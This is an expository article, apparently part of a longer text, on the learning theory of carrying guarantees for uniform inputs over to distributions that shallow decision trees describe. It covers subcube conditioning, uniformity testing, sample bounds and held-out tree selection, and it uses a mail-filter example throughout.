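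Each leaf fixes some features, so the base learner must be able to learn the target function with those features fixed. The theorem therefore requires the concept class to be closed under restrictions, meaning that fixing a feature in any function in the class gives another function in the class. DNF formulas have this property. Fixing "no link" deletes the terms that require a link, fixing "link" shortens them, and the result is still a DNF formula. The class of formulas whose terms all have the same length is not closed under restrictions, because fixing a feature can shorten some terms and leave others unchanged.

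The leaves will be only approximately uniform, since the tree is built from estimates, but any base learner tolerates a small deviation. If a leaf is at total variation distance η from uniform, then m examples from it are at distance at most mη from m uniform examples. No event's probability can differ between the two samples by more than this distance, so when η is below 1/(3m), the learner's probability of success falls by at most 1/3. Running the learner several times and keeping the model that does best on held-out data restores the confidence. For a learner that uses 1,000 examples, it is enough for each leaf to be within 1/3,000 of uniform.

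### The theorem and its cost

Suppose the class is closed under restrictions, and some algorithm learns it to error ε from m uniform examples in time polynomial in n and m. Then Blanc and colleagues' theorem gives an algorithm that learns the class to error of order ε under every distribution of decision-tree complexity d, using

poly(n) × (dm/ε)^O(d)

examples, and time polynomial in that number. The factor m is there because the tree must be accurate to about ε/(3m), not just ε.

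For constant d, a polynomial-time learner stays polynomial. Verbeurgt's quasipolynomial algorithm for DNF formulas stays quasipolynomial even when d grows as a power of log n, whereas the best algorithm for arbitrary distributions takes time exponential in about n^(1/3). These distributions are therefore an intermediate case between uniform and arbitrary inputs. But the bound is too large to help decide how much data to collect. With d = 3, m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the quantity in brackets is 30,000, and its cube is 2.7 × 10^13 even if the constant hidden in the exponent is 1.

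A more robust base learner lowers the requirement. If its error rises by at most cη when its inputs are at distance η from uniform, c replaces m. With c = 10, the same calculation gives 27 million. The theorem also extends to agnostic learning, in which the target may lie outside the class and the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in the class.

### Subcube conditioning

Computing the influence of feature i means comparing the probabilities of two inputs that differ only in that feature. With 100 features, ordinary samples will almost never include both. Blanc and colleagues therefore assume a stronger form of access called subcube conditioning, in which the algorithm specifies a subcube and receives deployment inputs drawn from inside it, however rare it is. Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty (2017) were the first to study this kind of access in its own right, in *Property Testing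 of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples*.

The influence estimator draws an input x from deployment, then draws repeatedly from the subcube that contains only x and its twin. If a fraction p of these draws equal x, the estimate is |2p − 1|, and the algorithm averages the estimates over many choices of x. For x₁ in the three-feature example, an input with x₁ = x₂ = −1 has probability 12.5% and its twin has probability 20%, so p is about 0.385 and the estimate is 0.23. Inputs with x₂ = +1 give 0.43. Since x₂ is −1 in 65% of deployment and +1 in 35%, the average is 0.3, the correct value.

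Chen, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Junta Distributions with Subcube Conditioning*, compare subcube conditioning to a membership query, in which a learner picks an input and is told its label. Draws from a subcube carry no labels, so finding the tree requires no labelling. They also study junta distributions, where an input's probability depends on only k of the n features, and show that subcube conditioning identifies enough of those features for a close approximation with roughly k log n/ε² queries. Doing the same from ordinary samples in much less than n^k time would be a breakthrough in learning theory.

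Whether an evaluator can have such access depends on where the inputs come from. The best case is when a program generates them. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) applies the idea to programs that output random rankings consistent with a list of constraints. Each binary feature records which of two items comes first, so an evaluator can fix a feature by adding a constraint to the program's input.

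An evaluator who uses a simulator of deployment has to be more careful, because the tree needs conditional draws and forcing a feature to take a value is an intervention. Suppose a mail simulator picks a sender and then decides whether to attach a file. Forcing it to attach a file leaves the mix of senders unchanged, but fraudsters may be over-represented among real messages with attachments. If the simulator can report the relative probability of two inputs, the evaluator can avoid this problem, since the influence estimator conditions only on pairs of inputs. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies exactly this weaker access, in which every feature but one is fixed. It amounts to one step of a Gibbs sampler, which re-draws a single feature given all the others. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without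 Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) suggests a situation where this access is easy to simulate but conditioning on larger subcubes might not be. The search for the tree also needs draws from inside its leaves, which ordinary sampling can supply unless a leaf is rare. The resulting tree describes the simulator's distribution, so it is useful only as far as the simulator matches deployment.

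A database is a harder case than it looks. *Faster Sublinear Algorithms using Conditional Sampling* (Gouleakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2016) models conditional sampling as a query that returns a random stored record meeting a condition. This is all an evaluator needs if the distribution of interest is the database itself. Chen and colleagues give the example of a large join, a table formed by combining several smaller ones. An evaluator can fix some of its attributes by filtering the smaller tables before combining them, which takes little extra computation.

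A log of past inputs is only a sample of deployment, though. It can contain plenty of messages with a link and an unknown sender, but if it holds a million messages with 100 features each, it will usually not contain the twin of a particular message x. Every draw from the pair then equals x, so p is 1 and the estimator gives every feature an influence of 1, even if deployment is uniform and the true influences are all 0. An evaluator also cannot make the public send new messages with 99 features fixed in advance.

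In 2025, Blanc and colleagues criticised their own reliance on this access. The 2023 algorithm conditions on sets of constant size, which they call a near-maximal amount of conditioning, and they conceded that this replaces the assumption of uniform inputs with one that is arguably just as unrealistic. They also proved that finding the decomposition from ordinary samples alone requires exponentially many of them.

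### When ordinary samples are enough

For monotone distributions, the 2023 algorithm needs no conditional access. A distribution is monotone if switching a feature from −1 to +1 never makes an input less likely. All the differences between twins then have the same sign, the absolute values in the definition of influence make no difference, and the sum collapses to

Inf_i(D) = Pr[x_i = +1] − Pr[x_i = −1].

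This is just the feature's average value, which anyone can estimate from a sample.

Without monotonicity, a feature can have influence even when its average is 0. In the three-feature example, exactly half of deployment inputs have x₁ = +1, so the average of x₁ is 0, but its influence is 0.3. Setting x₁ to +1 makes an input more common when x₂ = −1 and less common when x₂ = +1, and the two effects cancel. An algorithm that used only averages would therefore rule out splitting on x₁ first, and would detect its influence only after splitting on x₂.

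The condition can be relaxed slightly. *Testing Unate Distributions* (Lee, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) defines a distribution as unate if each feature either consistently makes inputs more common or consistently makes them less common. Reversing the coding of the features that make inputs less common makes the distribution monotone, so a feature's influence is the absolute value of its average. Every distribution with independent features is unate. This year's mail is not unate, because adding a link raises the frequency of a message with an unknown sender and an attachment from 2% to 30% but lowers the frequency of a message with neither from 50% to 3%.

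A team that relies on monotonicity has to assume it, because testing it with ordinary samples requires exponentially many of them. Chakrabarty, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Monotonicity Testing of High-Dimensional Distributions with Subcube Conditioning* that about n/ε² subcube queries are enough. Their test, like the influence estimator, conditions only on pairs of twins, so a team that could run it could also estimate the influences directly and would not need to assume monotonicity. For unate distributions, Lee and colleagues give a test of the same kind that uses about n^(3/2)/ε² queries.

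### Pieces that are not uniform, and corrupted data

Blanc and colleagues made two further criticisms in 2025 that would apply even with perfect conditional access. First, the 2023 method can only divide a distribution into uniform pieces. In the earlier example of 100 independent features, each equal to +1 with probability 0.7, the pieces become uniform only after a tree has split on all 100. Second, unless the pieces are uniform, influence is not a good sign that a feature needs a split. Each feature in the example has a high influence of 0.4, for a total of 40, even though a single product distribution describes the data without any splits.

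The method can also lose the noise tolerance of the base learner. A robust learner tolerates an adversary corrupting a small share of its examples, but the method has to build the tree before running the learner, and building the tree requires very accurate influence estimates. Each estimate must be accurate to within the smaller of τ/4 and ε/n, which is about 0.00035 when d = 3, ε = 0.1 and n = 100.

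Suppose 99.9% of messages are uniform over 100 features and the other 0.1% are copies of one template. The distribution is within 0.001 of uniform, so the copies would barely affect a robust learner. But every feature now has influence 0.001, because the template is far more common than the message that differs from it only in that feature. The total influence is therefore 0.1, a hundred times the distance. Total influence was a fair substitute for distance only because the distribution had low depth, and a single template removes that property. An adversary who chooses the corruption can use this sensitivity to make the search choose a tree whose leaves are far from uniform, where the base learner's guarantee no longer applies. The lifter that Blanc and colleagues built in 2025 avoids both problems by never estimating influences.

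## What can samples from deployment reveal, and what can they not?

The 2023 lifting algorithm needs subcube conditioning because an ordinary log of deployment inputs contains too little information about influence. But the same log is enough to measure how often a fixed model is wrong. The owner of the mail filter can draw N of this year's messages at random, find the correct label for each, and count the filter's mistakes.

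Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of mistakes in the sample is likely to be from the true error. The two differ by ε or more with probability at most

2 exp(−2ε²N).

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and this probability must be at most 0.05. That requires N = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 messages, regardless of the number of features or the shape of the deployment distribution. With reweighted uniform items, by contrast, 200 slightly biased features could raise the requirement to about 14 million. The inequality also holds for draws without replacement, which is how Blanc and colleagues used it in 2025, so the owner can sample from a finite log.

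A sample of 18,445 messages is large enough whatever the error rate. If the owner already knows that the rate is near 1%, about 380 messages give the same margin, but that one-point margin is then as large as the rate. The draws must be independent, so 18,445 consecutive messages are not a valid sample if half of them come from one campaign. The owner must also choose the filter before drawing the sample. An owner who uses one sample to choose among 1,000 filters needs all 1,000 estimates to be accurate at once, which takes about 53,000 messages.

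### Rare failures and rare regions

A filter with error rate p makes no mistakes on N messages with probability (1 − p)^N, which is 5% when p is about 3/N. A test with no mistakes therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/N. For 18,445 messages, that limit is 0.016%, so the filter could still make 16,000 mistakes a day at a mail provider that handles 100 million messages daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the provider would need about three million labelled messages without a mistake.

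An accurate estimate of the average error rate can also hide a high error rate on a rare kind of message. If 0.1% of deployment messages come from one region of the input space, a sample of 10,000 will include about ten of them. The filter could misclassify all ten and its measured error would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The table shows how little a sample of 10,000 can establish about rare regions.

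| Region's share of deployment | Messages from it in 10,000 | Highest plausible error inside if all are correct | Deployment messages needed for ±1 point inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 184,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 3% | 1.8 million |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | 18 million |
| 0.01% | 1 | 95% | 184 million |

The last column is 18,445 divided by the region's share. An owner who can request messages from inside the region, as subcube conditioning allows, needs only 18,445, no matter how rare the region is.

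### Testing whether inputs are uniform

The average error is one number, whereas a distribution over n binary features has 2^n probabilities. Before relying on a theorem about uniform inputs, a team would want to know whether its inputs are uniform, or at least how far from uniform they are.

A few hundred messages will reveal some departures from uniformity, such as 100 features that each equal +1 with probability 0.7. But inputs can pass simple checks without being uniform. Suppose one feature always equals the product of two others, and the rest are fair coins. Every feature is balanced and every pair is uncorrelated, yet half of the possible inputs never occur. To conclude that inputs are uniform, the team needs a test that would detect every distribution at total variation distance of, say, 0.5 or more from uniform.

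Repeated inputs provide such a test. Two draws from D are equal with probability M/2^n, where M is the mean squared density ratio from the squared-ratio bound. M is 1 for uniform inputs, its lowest possible value, and at least 1 + 4η² if D is at total variation distance η from uniform. If only half of the inputs occur, each equally often, then M is 2 and repeats are twice as common as under uniform inputs. In 2000, Goldreich and Ron proposed counting the pairs of equal inputs in a sample and rejecting uniformity if there are too many.

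With 40 binary features there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. A million uniform draws contain 0.45 matching pairs on average, or 0.91 if only half of the inputs occur, and one sample is not enough to tell these cases apart reliably. With ten million draws the averages rise to 45 and 91, and the cases are easy to tell apart. For n features, the number of draws has to be a modest multiple of 2^(n/2), the square root of the number of possible inputs. For 100 features, that square root is about 1.1 × 10^15. A provider that received a billion messages a day would need about 3,000 years to collect that many.

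No test can reliably distinguish uniform inputs from every non-uniform alternative with far fewer than 2^(n/2) samples. Suppose someone secretly picks half of all possible inputs at random and draws messages uniformly from that half. Until a message repeats, the team sees a random collection of distinct inputs, just as it would if all inputs were equally likely. Only repeats can reveal the difference, and they become likely only at around 2^(n/2) draws.

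Smaller distances take more samples to detect. Paninski proved in 2008 that any test for distance ε needs on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε² samples. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) shows that counting repeats matches this bound up to a constant factor. The constant in the proof is 3,200, so the guarantee for 40 features and a distance of 0.5 requires about 3.4 billion draws, although the calculation above suggests that ten million are plenty for a random half.

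Real inputs are never exactly uniform, so a team would rather estimate their distance from uniform than test whether they are uniform. The earlier mixture combined uniform messages with 0.1% copies of one template. With 40 features, a sample of 10,000 from it contains about 50 matching pairs, where a uniform sample would almost certainly contain none. The test correctly rejects uniformity, even though the mixture is within 0.001 of it. Valiant and Valiant proved in 2011 that estimating the distance takes about 2^n/n samples, the figure mentioned earlier. Ignoring constants, that is 27 billion for 40 features and about 10^28 for 100. Monotone distributions are only somewhat easier, even though a team can estimate their influences from simple averages. The best algorithm that Blanc and colleagues knew of in 2023 still needed 2^(n − Θ(√n log n)) samples to estimate their distance from uniform.

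### Why samples cannot show how deep the tree is

The 2023 lifter requires inputs to be uniform only within each leaf of a shallow decision tree. A team without subcube conditioning might hope to use ordinary samples to find such a tree, or at least to learn whether one exists.

The secret half does not settle the matter by itself, because some halves are simple. The inputs with x₁ = +1 are half of the cube, and a tree that asks one question separates them from the rest. In 2025, Blanc and colleagues proved that a random half is almost never simple in this way. They consider two cases:

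- D is uniform, so its decision-tree complexity is 0.
- D is so complicated that every distribution within total variation distance 1/3 of it has complexity at least n − O(log n), which is almost the maximum.

Any algorithm that tells these cases apart with probability at least 2/3 needs on the order of 2^(n/2) samples.

The proof chooses a random set S of half the inputs and makes D uniform on S. Take any subcube with K inputs. About K/2 of them should be in S, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that the share lies outside the range from one third to two thirds with probability at most

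2 exp(−K/18).

With 100 features, a subcube of codimension 88 contains 4,096 inputs, so this probability is below 10^−98. Each feature is fixed at −1, fixed at +1 or free, so there are 3^100 subcubes, or about 5 × 10^47. The probabilities for all subcubes of codimension 88 or less therefore add up to less than 10^−50, which bounds the chance that S is badly unbalanced in any of them.

No tree of depth 88 describes D well. Inside each leaf, D gives density ratio 2 to the inputs in S and 0 to the others, but the tree has to give them all the same ratio. At least a third of the leaf's inputs are in S and at least a third are not, so whatever ratio the tree uses, the leaf adds at least a third of its share of the cube to the total variation distance. The leaves' shares add up to 1, so the distance is at least 1/3.

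Blanc and colleagues first show that every possible leaf is bad, so any tree made from such leaves must be bad too. This avoids counting trees, which a more obvious proof would require because it would bound the chance that one particular tree fits and then add up these bounds over all trees. There are about n^(2^d) trees of depth d, and for n = 100 and d = 88 that number has more than 10^26 digits.

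A sample of 2^(n/2)/20 messages, which is 5.6 × 10^13 for 100 features, has at most a 0.25% chance of containing a repeat. Without repeats, samples from a random half of the possible messages look the same as uniform samples. An algorithm must therefore answer "uniform" about equally often in both cases, so it cannot be right two thirds of the time in each.

Despite this result, learning from samples is possible when someone guarantees that a shallow tree exists. The 2023 paper by Blanc and colleagues lists earlier algorithms that do this. One, by Chen and Moitra, learns distributions of complexity d in time 2^(2^O(d)) × n^d, which is polynomial in n for any fixed d. These algorithms approximate the distribution without producing a tree, so they can't replace the search in the lifter. But they show that the obstacle is getting the guarantee. A team can't get it from samples alone, because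 inputs that look uniform in a trillion samples might come from a distribution of depth 0 or depth 88.

The team can still train a model as if the guarantee held, then test it on 18,445 fresh labelled messages from deployment. If the assumption was wrong and made the model less accurate, the measured error will be high.

### Do such distributions occur?

A fair objection to the lower bound is that it may depend on distributions that nobody will encounter. No mail server draws messages from a random half of all possible inputs. For 100 features, specifying that half means listing about 6 × 10^29 inputs. There are far more possible halves than short programs, so for almost every half, no short program can generate messages from it.

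Theorists call a distribution samplable if a circuit of modest size, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, can turn fair coin flips into inputs with the right probabilities. In 1993, Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton introduced a version of PAC learning in which the learner only has to succeed on these distributions. The restriction seems mild, since whatever produces deployment inputs has to do so in a reasonable time.

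Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) prove in *Samplability makes learning easier* that a class of target functions can need exponentially many examples under arbitrary distributions but only polynomially many under samplable ones. Their construction uses an evasive set, a large set H of inputs that no small circuit can sample from except by memorising some of its members.

A circuit can always memorise a few members of H and output only those, so the definition ignores the k most frequent members. H evades circuits with s gates if, for every distribution that such a circuit generates, the members of H outside some set of k have total probability less than ε. The paper shows that k can be as small as order (s log s)/ε, even though H is exponentially large. The proof resembles the one about trees and chooses H at random. For any one distribution, the chance that H fails this condition is at most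 exp(−εk/6). There are few enough circuits with s gates that these chances add up to less than 1, so some set H evades them all.

The functions in the class label every input outside H with 0 and may label the members of H in any way. If deployment were spread evenly over H, a learner would have to see most members of H, because knowing one member's label doesn't help predict another's. With a samplable deployment distribution, the learner can memorise the labels it sees and answer 0 for everything else. If k is 1,000, ε is 1% and the learner sees 100,000 examples, the frequent members it missed have a total probability of at most about 0.4% on average. The other members of H add less than 1%, so the expected error is below 1.4%.

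No practical program could compute most functions in this class, so Blanc and colleagues also prove a result for functions that small circuits can compute. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert. It also assumes that some evasive set is explicit, meaning that a small circuit can check whether an input belongs to it. Under both assumptions, some class of small circuits takes more than polynomial time to learn in the standard PAC model but polynomial time under samplable distributions. Proving that explicit evasive sets exist would prove P ≠ NP, so an unconditional result is unlikely soon. But Blanc and colleagues show that such sets exist when every algorithm can consult the same random function, which is evidence that the second assumption is reasonable.

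The objection therefore has some force, since a lower bound may depend entirely on distributions that no process could generate. But both classes were constructed to prove this point, and neither result shows that DNF formulas are easier to learn. The benefit can also disappear when the deployment circuit is allowed to be larger. For every s, the paper constructs a class that is learnable from polynomially many examples when the circuit has s gates, but needs exponentially many once it may have about s × n × log s gates. Samplability is also only a minimum requirement, since most distributions that a computer could generate look nothing like mail.

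### Enough samples but not enough time

Samplability also removes the need for 2^(n/2) samples when testing uniformity. Suppose a program of at most 10,000 bits generates the deployment inputs. A tester can list every such program and, for each one whose output is at distance 0.5 or more from uniform, record the set of inputs it produces more often than the uniform distribution does. If that program were generating the deployment inputs, they would fall in its set at least 50 percentage points more often than uniform inputs would. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 55,500 deployment inputs are enough to estimate the frequencies of all these sets to within 25 points at once. If every frequency is close to its uniform value, the tester can rule out all of these far-from-uniform programs.

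For 100 features, 55,500 messages replace about 10^15. But the list contains about 2^10,000 programs, too many to ever run them all.

*Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* (Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about sample sizes. Polynomially many samples are enough to test whether messages come from a known samplable distribution, as long as an efficient process generated the messages. The distribution need not be uniform, and the messages may depend on one another. Allowing dependence weakens the guarantee. For example, a source might choose at random each morning whether to send proper messages or junk all day. If it sends junk on 10% of days, the tester will accept it on the other 90%. The guarantee is therefore only that a source at distance ε from the target passes with probability at most about 1 − ε.

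Whether the tester can also be fast depends on cryptography. Cavalar and colleagues show that if one-way functions do not exist, every samplable distribution has an efficient test. If they exist, there is no efficient test for any samplable distribution whose entropy, a measure of its randomness, grows at least as a power of n. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, and much of modern encryption relies on their existence. This limit does not apply to the mail example, which has only eight possible inputs, so a tester can simply count how often each occurs.

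The proof of impossibility uses a pseudorandom generator, an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a uniform one. Suppose a generator turns 128 random bits into 1,000 binary features. It has at most 2^128 outputs, and *Pseudorandomness and Combinatorial Constructions* explains that a uniform input is among them with probability at most 2^−872. The total variation distance from uniform is therefore almost 1, the largest possible. Trying every seed would expose the generator, but no efficient test can. To defeat a test for some other distribution, Cavalar and colleagues take a program that samples from it and replace the program's random bits with the output of such a generator.

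This extends beyond one construction. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* states that one-way functions exist exactly when there are two efficiently samplable distributions that are far apart but that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. Such inputs also occur in practice. For example, the contents of an encrypted attachment are meant to look random to anyone without the key.

Pseudorandom inputs are a much smaller problem for measuring a model's error than for testing the distribution's shape. If a short computation can check whether the model's answer is correct, it is also an efficient test of the inputs. It finds mistakes at rate e on uniform inputs and at rate D(B) in deployment, and a noticeable difference between these rates would distinguish the generator's output from uniform inputs. Pseudorandomness rules this out, so the two error rates must be almost equal, even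 though the earlier total variation bound allows the deployment error to take any value.

The argument fails when no short computation can check the answer. For example, a program without the decryption key cannot determine whether an encrypted attachment contains a fraudulent invoice. A filter's error on such messages could differ greatly from its error on uniform inputs. To measure that error, the owner would have to ask recipients what the files contained. Correct answers for 18,445 randomly chosen messages would again be enough to estimate the average error.

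## How can a guarantee be carried over without learning the deployment distribution?

A random sample of correctly labelled messages is enough to measure a model's error, even when learning the distribution would take an infeasibly large sample. The lifter that Blanc and colleagues built in 2025 relies on this. Their 2023 method uses subcube conditioning to find a tree with uniform leaves before it trains any models. The 2025 lifter instead trains a model for every possible leaf, then uses labelled examples to choose the tree whose models make the fewest mistakes. It needs only labelled random examples from deployment, as in ordinary PAC learning.

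The theorem still assumes that some tree of depth d divides the deployment distribution into leaves where the base learner's guarantee holds, for instance because the inputs there are uniform. The team has to choose d, but it doesn't have to know which features the tree splits on.

### Why low training error is not enough

Training the base learner in the leaves of every tree of depth d and keeping the tree with the fewest mistakes on the training examples can select the wrong tree. In the right tree, the guarantee holds in every leaf, so the models there are accurate. In the wrong trees, the distribution in some leaves is not uniform, so the base learner may return anything there, including a model that has memorised its training examples.

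Suppose messages have 50 features. The link and unknown-sender features agree in 92% of messages, as in this year's mail, and the other 48 are independent fair coin flips. If a tree splits on the link and sender features, the messages at each leaf are uniform over the other 48. Now suppose a good learner for uniform inputs has one added rule. If any two features agree in more than 60% of the examples, it stores the examples with their labels and labels every other message fine. This rule almost never applies on uniform inputs, so it does no harm there. In 1,000 uniform examples, the chance that any of the 1,225 pairs of features agrees that often is below one in 100,000.

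Suppose that 30% of messages are fraudulent and that the learner's models in the right tree are wrong on 1% of the training examples. In a tree that splits on two of the other features, the link and the sender still agree in about 92% of the messages in each leaf, so the learner memorises the training examples and makes no mistakes on them. It then misses practically every new fraudulent message, because new messages almost never match a stored one. A team that chose by training error would prefer this tree to the right one and get an error of 30% on new messages.

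The learner in this example is contrived, but a guarantee for uniform inputs doesn't rule it out. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler case, due to Benedek and Itai, in which training error is misleading even on the distribution the learner was designed for. Inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The target function assigns label 1 either to every number or to only finitely many, and label 0 to the rest. A learner needs only one example, because it can predict 1 everywhere if that example has label 1 and 0 everywhere otherwise. But if the target is 1 everywhere, the class also contains a function that labels the training numbers 1 and all other numbers 0. That function has no training error, however large the sample, but is wrong on a new number with probability 1.

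### The algorithm that works

The repair is to choose the tree on examples that played no part in training. Blanc and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a training sample and a separate test sample of labelled deployment examples.
2. For every subcube of codimension d, run the base learner on the training examples inside it and keep the resulting model.
3. Count each model's mistakes on the test examples inside its own subcube.
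4. Find the tree of depth d whose leaves have the fewest test mistakes in total.
5. Output that tree with its leaf models, as the 2023 method does.

Step 4 can find the best tree by recursion, without listing every tree. A tree's mistakes are the sum of the mistakes in its leaves, so the best tree with a given first question uses the best subtree for each answer. For each subcube, the algorithm tries every remaining feature as the next question, adds up the mistakes of the best subtrees for the two answers, and keeps the feature with the lowest sum.

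Suppose a team has 1,000 test messages and allows two questions, drawn from three features. Only the leaf models use the messages' other features. The table shows made-up counts of test mistakes for each second question the team could choose after the first answer.

| First answer | Then ask about link | Then ask about sender | Then ask about attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | – | **20** | 55 |
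| Link | – | 85 | **15** |
| Known sender | **50** | – | 55 |
| Unknown sender | 55 | – | **50** |
| No attachment | **40** | 65 | – |
| Attachment | **30** | 40 | – |

The best tree that starts with the link makes 20 + 15 = 35 mistakes. Starting with the sender gives 100, and starting with the attachment gives 70. The algorithm returns the tree that first checks for a link, then checks the sender if there is no link and the attachment if there is one. This tree's test error is 3.5%.

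### Why the chosen tree is accurate

The proof has three parts, which cover training, testing and the search. Take d = 5, n = 50 features, a base learner that needs m = 1,000 examples, and ε = 0.05.

The training part of the proof concerns only the right tree, which has 32 leaves. As in 2023, the proof ignores leaves that receive less than ε/32 of deployment inputs, which adds at most ε to the error. Any other leaf receives at least one example in 640, so 640,000 training examples put about 1,000 in the rarest of them, and a somewhat larger sample allows for chance variation. For each of these leaves, the base learner then returns a model with error at most ε there, so the right tree with these models has a deployment error of at most 2ε. The learner's results in the millions of other subcubes don't matter here. If it fails with probability 0.1% in each of the 32 leaves, it succeeds in all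 of them at least 96.8% of the time.

For testing, Blanc and colleagues show that test error is within ε of deployment error for all trees simultaneously. The recursion then finds the tree with the lowest test error exactly. The right tree has a test error of at most 3ε, so the chosen tree does too, and its deployment error is at most 4ε.

How large the test sample must be depends on the number of trees. Once training is over, each subcube has one fixed model, so naming a tree determines a complete classifier. A tree of depth 5 asks at most 31 questions, each about one of 50 features, which allows at most 50^31 trees, or about 5 × 10^52. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the test sample misjudges any one of them by ε or more, and adding up these chances gives at most

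2 × 50^31 × exp(−2ε²N).

This is below 5% when N is about 25,000. The required N grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees, so a 53-digit number of trees multiplies the N needed for a single classifier by at most about 34.

This calculation does not depend on the base learner. Whether it is a lookup table or a large neural network, 25,000 test examples are enough, because its models are fixed before the test sample is drawn. If the same examples were used to train the models and choose the tree, the models would depend on them. The proof would then have to cover every model the learner might have returned, and for a learner that can memorise, there may be no useful limit on their number.

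Hopkins and colleagues use two samples similarly, but for a different problem. They turn a learner that works only when the target belongs to its class into one that comes close to the best function in the class for any target. Their procedure runs the original learner on every labelling of an unlabelled sample that some function in the class could produce, then keeps the model that makes the fewest mistakes on a second, labelled sample. The labelled sample has to grow with the number of examples the original learner needs. If that number is 1,000, the procedure may have to compare up to 2^1,000 models, which takes about 1,000/ε² labelled examples, or 400,000 at ε = 0.05, ignoring constants. The procedure is also too slow to be practical in general. Blanc and colleagues avoid both problems because a tree of depth 5 allows far fewer combinations and their recursion doesn't have to go through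 them one by one.

### What it would cost to run

In general, the lifter needs O(2^d × m/ε) training examples and O(2^d × ln n/ε²) test examples. The next table leaves out the hidden constants, so it gives 50,000 test examples at depth 5 instead of the 25,000 from the direct calculation. The last column assumes each run of the base learner takes one second on one processor.

| Depth | Training examples | Test examples | Subcubes to train on | Training time |
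|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 3,100 | 100 | under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 80,000 | 6,300 | 4,900 | 82 minutes |
| 3 | 160,000 | 12,500 | 156,800 | 44 hours |
| 4 | 320,000 | 25,000 | 3.7 million | 43 days |
| 5 | 640,000 | 50,000 | 68 million | 2.1 years |

The runs are independent, so 1,000 processors would finish the last row in about 19 hours. The number of features is the greater obstacle. With 1,000 features instead of 50, the test sample at depth 5 rises only to about 88,000, but there are 2.6 × 10^14 subcubes. The same processors would need more than 8,000 years.

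The new lifter needs much less data than the 2023 method. For d = 3, m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the 2023 bound was 2.7 × 10^13 examples, ignoring constants, whereas the new lifter needs about 80,000 for training and a few thousand for testing. However, its running time grows like n^d. The 2023 search could discard features with little influence, but the new lifter has no influence estimates, so it must try them all.

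The guarantee is also weaker than the value of ε suggests. With ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 4ε, or 20%. Guaranteeing at most 5% requires ε = 0.0125, which raises the requirements at depth 5 to about 2.6 million training examples and 800,000 test examples, even if the base learner still needs only 1,000. The actual error may be far below the bound, and the test sample will show it if so.

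Software that searches for the best decision tree already runs into the limit on depth. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) reports that the problem is NP-hard and that most state-of-the-art methods do not get past depth three. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) gave several methods 600 seconds each. STreeD, an exact search by dynamic programming, returned trees only up to depth 4 when it used all the features. The lifter would be slower on the same data because it has to train a model at each leaf, where these programs put a fixed label.

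The same experiments also show why choosing tree depth by training performance is risky. Deeper trees can fit the training data better, but average test accuracy was highest at depth 3 on two of the five datasets, at depth 4 on two others and at depth 5 on the last.

A team with 50 features could let the tree split on only 20 of them and still use all 50 in the leaf models. At depth 5, this reduces the number of subcubes from 68 million to about 500,000, which would take six days of training on one processor. The theorem then requires the stronger assumption that some suitable tree splits on only those 20 features. If that assumption is wrong, the test error is still accurate, so the team would at least see a poor result.

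People already use trees with a trained model in each leaf, known as model trees. *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (2025) uses integer programming to find the best trees with a linear classifier in each leaf, and tests them on 25 classification problems. The lifting theorem does not cover those trees because it requires a base learner with a proven guarantee and a separate sample for choosing the tree.

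### Other base distributions and corrupted examples

The proof needs only a base learner that works on the distribution in each leaf of the right tree. Those distributions don't have to be uniform, so the theorem also applies to other families of distributions. The family must be closed under restrictions, meaning that fixing some features of any distribution in the family gives another member of it. One reason is that the algorithm trains only on subcubes of codimension exactly d. Where the right tree is shallower than that, the algorithm has to split the leaves further, and the base learner must still work on the parts. The class of target functions must also be closed under restrictions, as in the 2023 paper.

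Product distributions meet this condition, because independent features stay independent when some of them are fixed. With a base learner for product distributions, the earlier example of 100 independent, biased features needs no tree, rather than one of depth 100. If the other features differ in frequency between mail with a link and mail without one, but are independent within each group, a tree with one question is enough. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) describes the lifting theorems as generalising earlier work by Blais, O'Donnell and Wimmer, who extended a learning method from uniform inputs to product distributions and small mixtures of them.

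The new lifter also keeps the base learner's tolerance for corrupted data. Suppose the base learner's error rises by at most cη when an adversary corrupts a share η of its examples. Blanc and colleagues prove that the lifted learner's error then rises by at most (2c + 2)η. If c is 10 and the adversary corrupts 0.1% of the examples, the base learner's error rises by up to 1 percentage point and the lifted learner's by up to 2.2. That much corruption could already distort the 2023 method's choice of tree.

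The new lifter is less fragile because it only counts mistakes. An adversary can concentrate the corrupted training examples in one leaf, but a small leaf adds little to the total error, and corrupting a large leaf takes many examples. Corrupted test examples can make the right tree look worse and another tree look better, each by at most the corrupted fraction of the test sample.

Lifting can preserve a base learner's replicability as well as its noise tolerance. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) adapts the 2023 approach to replicable learners, which usually return the same model when rerun on fresh data with the same internal randomness.

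### Pieces that no shallow tree describes

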